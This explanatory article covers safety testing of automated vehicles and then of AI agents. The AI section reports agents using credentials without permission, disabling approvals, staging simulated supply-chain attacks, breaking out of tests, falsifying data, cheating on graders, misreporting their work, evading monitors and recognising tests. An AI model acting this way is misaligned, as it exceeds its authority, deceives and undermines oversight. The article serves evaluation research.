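The public also has little access to the results. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers report to the authorities and the Commission, which share the information among themselves, but nobody has to publish it. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, the European Transport Safety Council proposes an EU agency that would collect data on automated and assisted driving, investigate serious collisions independently and publish its findings. Outsiders could then check whether vehicles perform as well on the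 road as their manufacturers predicted, though the uncertainty that Eriksson describes would remain.

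## What did testing miss in vehicles already on the road?

The best-documented failures on public roads come from the United States, where accident investigations and recall reports record events in detail, sometimes to a tenth of a second. A recall report describes the defect and the remedy but rarely the earlier tests, so outsiders usually have to infer why testing missed the problem. The cases below are sorted by the most likely reason.

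### A situation missing from the design

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 had detected her in good time. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the software made of her as she pushed a bicycle across the road:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
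| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It also could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking.

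Uber knew that its test vehicles would encounter jaywalkers. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met them while the software was driving, and the company trained operators on a closed course to watch for them. The fleet had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. One possible reason those miles did not lead to a fix is that when an operator brakes to avoid hitting a jaywalker, nobody sees what the software would have done unless engineers replay the moment in a simulator.

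The software's emergency rules made the crash worse. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. It was also designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before impact.

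The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Judging by the recorded speeds, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph, if the brakes had built up force as quickly as Uber later allowed.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to brake hard even when that can only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classed Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

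### Tests that were probably too simple

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked hard but hit the pedestrian too. Cruise had designed it to stay where it was or pull over after a collision, depending partly on which part of the car was involved. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software wrongly registered a side impact, so the car pulled over and dragged the pedestrian forward.

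Cruise does not say in the report whether it had tested a collision with someone lying on the ground. After the crash, it spent three weeks reviewing driving data and running simulations, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Developers would need 30 million to 300 million miles without such an event to rule out rates like these under the zero-failure bound, so they could hardly rely on road testing to find the problem.

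Hazard analysis had a better chance of finding this failure. If analysts apply the guide word "other than" to the location of the impact, they get a case in which the car mistakes a frontal collision for a side collision. They would then ask what happens if the car pulls over with a person in front of it or underneath. To test this, engineers have to keep the simulation running after the impact.

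Cruise updated the software so that the car would have stayed still in the October crash. The recall covered 950 driverless systems, which Cruise had already taken out of service.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had trouble with roadworks, a much more common situation. Six times in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes.

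In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes, which may have acted together: the software failed to recognise the roadworks, or it prioritised avoiding another hazard. A test with only signs and cones could reveal the first problem but not the second, which occurs only when there is something else to avoid.

These events also show why a fleet's miles are not independent trials. Five of the six Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars running the same software can all fail at the same closure, so a million miles without a failure are weaker evidence if the cars encountered only a few closures.

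Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. It recognised roadworks better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

**Emergency scenes.** NHTSA (2026) told developers in a letter dated 8 July 2026 that driverless vehicles showed a clear pattern of interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter names no company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that the details point towards Waymo, which has the largest US robotaxi fleet.

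NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. If NHTSA is right, developers should test these scenes as part of ordinary driving, in many variations. These could range from an easy case, such as a parked fire engine with its lights on, to a harder one in which smoke hides the engine, a hose crosses the lane and a police officer waves traffic through a red light. The letter does not describe individual incidents in enough detail to show which variations the developers had tested.

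NHTSA asked developers to present solutions by the end of July. It also says in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has started work on performance standards for automated vehicles.

### A response that was too weak

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down instead of stopping. The water swept it into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*, but nobody was hurt.

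Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping for such water on faster roads, but does not explain why the software behaved this way. One possible reason is that a vehicle that stops suddenly on a fast road could be hit from behind.

We do not know what Waymo's flood tests required. But this car would have passed a test of detection alone, or one that required it to slow down. A better rule would require the car to stop before any water it might not be able to cross. Testers would also need to include traffic behind the car, to check that the car stops early and gently enough.

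As a first remedy, Waymo reduced the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it began restricting driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This can prevent accidents quickly, but only if Waymo correctly predicts where and when roads will flood. In May, it was still developing the final remedy.

### An update that broke something

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and to wait until it turns them off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for buses but drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

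Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no such problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car on.

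| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| 22 September | First known failure |
| October | Engineers identify the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation, prompted by media reports |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car moved off while a student was crossing the street.

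The new prediction method and the old features may each have passed their own tests, since the failure came from using them together. A regression test, which repeats an old scenario on new software, could have caught the failure, but only if the test kept running after the car stopped, until the bus folded its stop arm.

### What crash rates leave out

These incidents do not show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Streetsblog reports that a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Waymo claims larger reductions for different kinds of crash, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). In a statement to The Robot Report,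 Waymo's chief safety officer also claimed one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year because the company had put more cars on the road, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

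The insurance institute's result is the most useful of these figures because it is independent, and a 68% reduction is large. But a crash rate leaves out failures that don't cause a crash, such as blocking an ambulance, illegally passing a school bus or driving through roadworks. Waymo's 12 school bus citations, for example, did not affect its crash rate.

A good average can hide poor results in one group or situation, as it did with the pedestrian detector that missed wheelchair users. For example, human drivers might have 1,000 crashes, 10 of them at roadworks, while robotaxis covering the same distance have 320, 50 of them at roadworks. The robotaxis would have 68% fewer crashes overall but five times as many at roadworks, so they would fail the EU's scenario-by-scenario comparison.

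Waymo started freeway service only in 2025, so its average crash rate comes mostly from city streets and is weak evidence of its safety on freeways. To decide whether a freeway ban would make travel safer, an authority would need the crash rate for freeways alone and would have to consider that some passengers would switch to cars with human drivers.

### How an incident becomes a test

A recording of one failure gives engineers a single concrete scenario. They can turn it into a useful set of tests in five steps:

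1. Rebuild the event from the vehicle's logs, including the road, the other road users and the software version.
2. Run the old software and check that it fails in the same way. If it does not, the reconstruction lacks something that contributed to the failure.
3. Vary the speeds, distances and timing, and add related situations from hazard analysis.
4. Set a pass rule that covers the whole event, such as waiting until the school bus folds its stop arm.
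5. Run the tests on the corrected software and on every later release.

After the Tempe crash, Volvo did something similar to the third step to find out what its own emergency braking would have done. It simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because braking gave her time to get out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walks in a straight line at a constant speed.

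Developers can also collect failures before they cause an incident. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tesla runs new software in customers' cars in "shadow mode", in which the software makes predictions but does not control the car. Tesla uses more than 200 triggers to detect discrepancies, such as an implausible change in another vehicle's estimated speed, and to select data to send back. It labels this data automatically, expands its tests, retrains the network and repeats the process.

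Shadow mode can find many perception errors cheaply, but it is less suited to testing how other people react to the software's driving, because the software does not control the car. Ullrich and colleagues add that Tesla has not explained how it establishes that software is safe enough to move from shadow mode to control.

### Whether the fixes prevent repeats

Both Uber and Cruise reported that their new software would have handled the original crash correctly. This is the minimum that a fix should achieve, and developers can meet it by correcting one narrow case. Waymo's record gives a better idea of what happens when corrected vehicles return to the road:

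| Problem | Fix | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | Better awareness of closures, April 2026 | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
| Roadworks | New software, June 2026 | Three cars entered a closure on 5 November |
| Flooded roads | Restrictions on where and when cars drive, April 2026 | Waymo suspended service in four cities in May |
| School buses | New software, November 2025 | Most of the incidents that NHTSA is reviewing |

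The flood suspensions covered Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributes the suspensions to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas, so the restrictions had not kept every car out of the water.

The school bus fix did not cover every way a car could make the same mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. A test based on the autumn failures would not have caught this failure unless it also included a wrong answer from the assistant.

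In November 2026, NHTSA began an inquiry into whether the school bus fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. That is a real improvement, because the 12 earlier citations came within 51 days, and at that rate Waymo would have received about 30 more between April and early November, excluding the summer holidays. However, the police do not catch every violation, and the improvement may come from changes Waymo made after the original fix.

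The roadworks failures have had the most serious consequences. The day after the three cars entered the closure on US Route 101, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of the car. Waymo's June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The update would not have helped on Interstate 280 if the car detected no construction zone there.

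On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will remain until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

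The fixes may have reduced the failure rate despite these repeats, but Waymo's recall reports do not include the number of closures, floods or school buses its cars handled correctly. If cars entered one closure in 100 before an update and one in 1,000 afterwards, the update would have prevented 90% of the failures, but a large fleet would still produce new ones. To show a rate below one in 1,000 by the zero-failure bound, Waymo would need 3,000 different closures without an entry, because 3,000 cars passing the same cones would test little more than one situation.

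## Can the method be used for language models and AI agents?

The techniques for finding failures carry over well to language models and to AI agents, which are language models that can act on requests using tools such as a browser or a terminal. But claims about coverage and failure rates carry over only to narrow products or to a defined body of past use. When Waymo's cars had trouble with floods, the company could keep them off certain roads. The developer of a general-purpose language model can't restrict it in this way, because people use it for everything from tax questions to software repairs.

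### Defining the function and listing the conditions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model launched in September 2026, describes a test based on a request to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it, without the user's permission, to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI's monitor flagged this as serious, although Astra was working on the task it had been given.

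Testers therefore have to define both the task and the limits on how an agent may do it. Albertini and colleagues had an easier job with their cargo-deck system, because an expert could calculate an acceptable range of free space for each image. Developers write general rules for agents instead. OpenAI's confirmation policy for Astra sets out when it should ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase.

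The policy greatly reduced the harm caused by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. In office tasks that OpenAI designed to make mistakes likely, Sol caused harm such as unauthorised payments or data leaks in 18.8% of runs without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Some of Sol's failures thus resembled those of the driving detector that ignored wheelchair users because nobody had defined "pedestrian".

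Hazard analysis also applies to AI agents. Applied to an agent's permissions, the guide word "more" describes an agent with wider access than its task needs. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra set up an hourly helper to repair failing code checks, enabled every available action on its chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for each action. Applied to the final report, "no" describes an agent that doesn't mention a broken search tool, and "as well as" describes one that reports a check it never ran. OpenAI tests for both of these reporting failures.

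Analysts can also list the conditions an AI agent may face, such as the task, the tools, the permissions and whatever blocks its progress. But the list for a general model has no natural end. A shuttle's designers can exclude heavy rain and make the shuttle stop when heavy rain starts, but a developer who excludes every unusual request no longer has a general-purpose model. A company that uses the same model only to handle refunds can list the accounts, tools and payment limits involved, so it can apply much more of the method.

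### Building the scenarios

Evaluators mostly combine three methods: writing a short "seed" description of a situation that another model expands into a full scene, replaying real tasks with a new model, and using a model to simulate the users and tools that the agent deals with.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used simulation to study a failure that had already happened. In several incidents in 2026, agents that had been told only to complete a cybersecurity test attacked real outside targets. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI recreated such tests with Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment. Astra was given a difficult challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. AISI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks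 to see what the model would attempt, but the model could not reach any real network.

Some runs ended in supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. Astra invented identities, made useful contributions to a simulated open-source project to gain its developers' trust, and then submitted malicious code. According to OpenAI's card, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded it more explicitly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives AISI's result as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. The figures may come from different sets of scenarios. They are all rates for situations that AISI built to tempt the model, so they can't be used to predict how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use.

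OpenAI's largest suite is closer to ordinary use. It contains 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had the new model redo the final turn. A language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the files. An automated monitor then rated the severity of each run from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

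| Result on the same tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Flags at severity 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Reasoning that showed awareness of a test | 9.6% | 2.8% |

If the two models had the same true rate of serious flags, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand. Astra did worse in one category, searching for passwords and keys.

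Replaying real tasks makes common situations appear as often as they do in use, which solves a problem that driving databases also have. But this suite covers only coding work at OpenAI, and the company cautions against treating the result as a measure of safety for outside users. The suite will also miss failures that build up over several exchanges, because only the last turn is new.

### Judging the results

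Judging whether an agent exceeded its authority requires interpretation, whereas a driving simulator can measure whether two cars touched. With tens of thousands of runs, another model does most of the interpreting. When serious failures are this rare, even a very accurate monitor can mislead. If it wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000, it would produce about 54 false alarms in OpenAI's suite, more than Astra's 34 serious flags. People can read those 34 transcripts to check for false alarms, but they cannot read the other 54,184 to find failures the monitor missed.

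Missed failures could also distort the comparison. OpenAI's monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious failures but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would be equally bad. A difference that large seems unlikely for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI says a monitor can usually recognise without the reasoning. It is more plausible for subtle failures, such as deliberately doing poor research.

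Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating on programming tasks. The automated graders flagged some runs that looked honest, and peralice at first suspected a bug in the graders. But the graders were right, because the model had claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code.

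Results also vary from run to run, so testers need to repeat each scenario. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of those runs. Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. A few sentences in the prompt can also affect whether a failure appears. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

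### Claiming coverage

Testers can calculate coverage for any list they write, including pairs of tools and permissions, but the result applies only to that list. The testing company Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios to measure how often models exploit flaws in a grader instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If each scenario were run once, a single failure would give a rate of 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs. More repeats would make the rate more precise for these 25 scenarios but wouldn't show how the model behaves in others.

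The zero-failure bound does apply to a replay of past use. The monitor flagged neither model at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that belong to a broader harmful plan. With 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000, even if the monitor misses nothing and the tasks are independent. That would mean about 55 failures a day in a service that handled a million such tasks daily. New users, new tools or a new model version would each make the bound less reliable.

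### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test, but only because engineers had programmed them to. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and may then behave better than it would in use. Suppose a model cheats in 30% of runs when it does not recognise a test and in 5% when it does. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the testers will measure

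0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

which is a third of the rate that users will experience.

Models now recognise many tests. Apollo found signs of this in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when the model reasoned for longest. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. thezvi takes this as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because the same score is weaker evidence of alignment if the model recognises more of the tests.

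Recognizing that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that the environment might not be real, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew that nobody could be hurt, the results are partly false alarms. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond what they were allowed to do.

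Evaluators have tried several remedies:

- **More realistic tests.** OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to tell original runs from Astra's replays. It mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. Even so, awareness of a test appeared in 9.6% of Astra's replays, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from a mix of models.
- **Separate results for unaware runs.** When OpenAI left out tasks on which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% on all tasks. Spoken recognition therefore does not explain the improvement, though silent recognition still might.
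- **Telling the model.** peralice added a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.
- **Suppressing recognition inside the model.** Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by weakening internal signals linked to fake or suspicious content. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that misbehaviour rose in some cases, but the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

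The Anthropic experiment is the most convincing of these because it directly changed the model's recognition of the test and measured the effect. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Anyone can add a line to the prompt, but only a large change in behaviour is informative. A small one could mean that the model behaves the same either way, or that it had already recognised the test. Reading the model's reasoning will probably become less reliable. Financial Express reports that, when the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra followed instructions to alter it in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

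### Tests that enter the training data

Language models learn from text collected on a huge scale, so a public test and its answers can end up in the training data by accident. The model may then repeat an answer it has seen instead of solving the problem. Developers can also tune a car to a published scenario, but only deliberately. Articles about how evaluators build their tests may also help the next model recognise those tests.

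One remedy is to write new tests after training ends. OpenAI wrote two such tests after training Astra. In the first, a safety monitor has just blocked an agent's command. Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In the second, a similar test with access warnings and content restrictions, Sol looked for a way round in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra cannot have memorised either test, so these results are better evidence of general improvement than a high score on an old benchmark would be.

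Another remedy is to keep the source of some tests away from the training team. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers that try to get harmful help from them. It also tests the models on a fixed set of such attacks, and it took half the prompts in that set from an attacker it had not used in training. Testers of a runway detector might similarly reserve whole airports for testing.

As with image test sets, evaluators need a steady supply of new tests, and private ones are harder for outsiders to check.

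### A cancelled release and a source of new scenarios

OpenAI's tests have stopped at least one release. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes acted beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. However, Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had improved by becoming less likely to stop before finishing a task. Engineers face a similar trade-off with a car that must avoid hitting pedestrians without braking for every shadow.

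This is good evidence that the tests can detect a regression and that OpenAI will sometimes act on one at a commercial cost, but weaker evidence that it applies a consistent standard. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The problem may have been milder than GPT-6.1's, but outsiders would need pass marks fixed in advance to judge that.

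Failures outside the planned tests supply new scenarios. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI then took some of the hardest problems from the benchmark involved and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding test equipment. Attacking that target counts as cheating. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, the model Sol made substantial attacks on it in 55.4% of runs, which suggests that the reconstruction reproduces part of the original failure. The Astra model never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

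Astra did attack in AISI's supply-chain scenarios, which came from the same kind of incident. Similarly, Waymo's fix for one way its cars passed school buses did not prevent another. OpenAI acknowledges that its test covers only two planted services.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a later incident, on 20 September, in which a different model in training, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours more. A scenario based on this incident should therefore test both whether the agent looks for a way out and how quickly the operators stop it.

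### What formal approval exists

No authority approves a general-purpose model before release the way one approves a vehicle. The closest equivalent is the EU's AI Act, which covers particular uses. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. It must test the system against measures and probability thresholds that it set in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider does the assessment itself. Amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 delayed the requirements for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the same amendments, the requirements apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

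An intended purpose partly serves as an operational design domain, because it limits the users, inputs and errors that testers have to examine. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but do not need a certificate for each release.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart. At that pace, many models would be in use before an annual audit covered them.

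The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) ties testing to a stated mission. According to the guidebook, traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and small changes in input can alter them. Frequent changes to the system make testing harder still. Test teams should therefore join a project early, make sure that its requirements are testable, and help shape the "concept of employment", which describes how the forces will use the system.

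For example, if a model's only job is to summarise maintenance reports for one type of aircraft, testers can sample real reports, list the omissions that would endanger a crew, and set a limit for each. Their results would no longer apply if the crew began using the model to plan flights. The 2025 guidebook leaves the problems specific to testing generative AI, including language models, to later releases.
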